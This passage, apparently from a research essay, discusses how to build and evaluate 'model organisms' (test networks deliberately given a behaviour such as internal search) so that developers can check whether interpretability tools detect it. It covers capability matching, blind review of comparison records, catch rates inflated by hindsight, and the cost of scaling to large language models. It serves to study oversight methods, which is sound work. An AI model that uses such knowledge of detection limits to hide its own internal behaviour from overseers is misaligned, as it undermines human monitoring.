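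*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that test models of this kind should show the behaviour reliably, remain as capable as the original model, and give no obvious, unrealistic signs of the behaviour in their text or internal activity. When the behaviour is search, the developer should also require that the comparison network acquire it through the same kind of training as the network in question.

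The people reading the comparison records should not know which networks search. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence for internal warning signs comes from researchers who studied a finished mechanism and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. A catch rate measured that way would overstate what a developer could catch without knowing what form the search takes.

Training 59 comparison runs may be affordable for small Sokoban networks, but it is not for large language models. Smaller language models are a doubtful substitute. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning strengthens with model size, so a small comparison model might not develop the kind of search that the developer fears in the large one.
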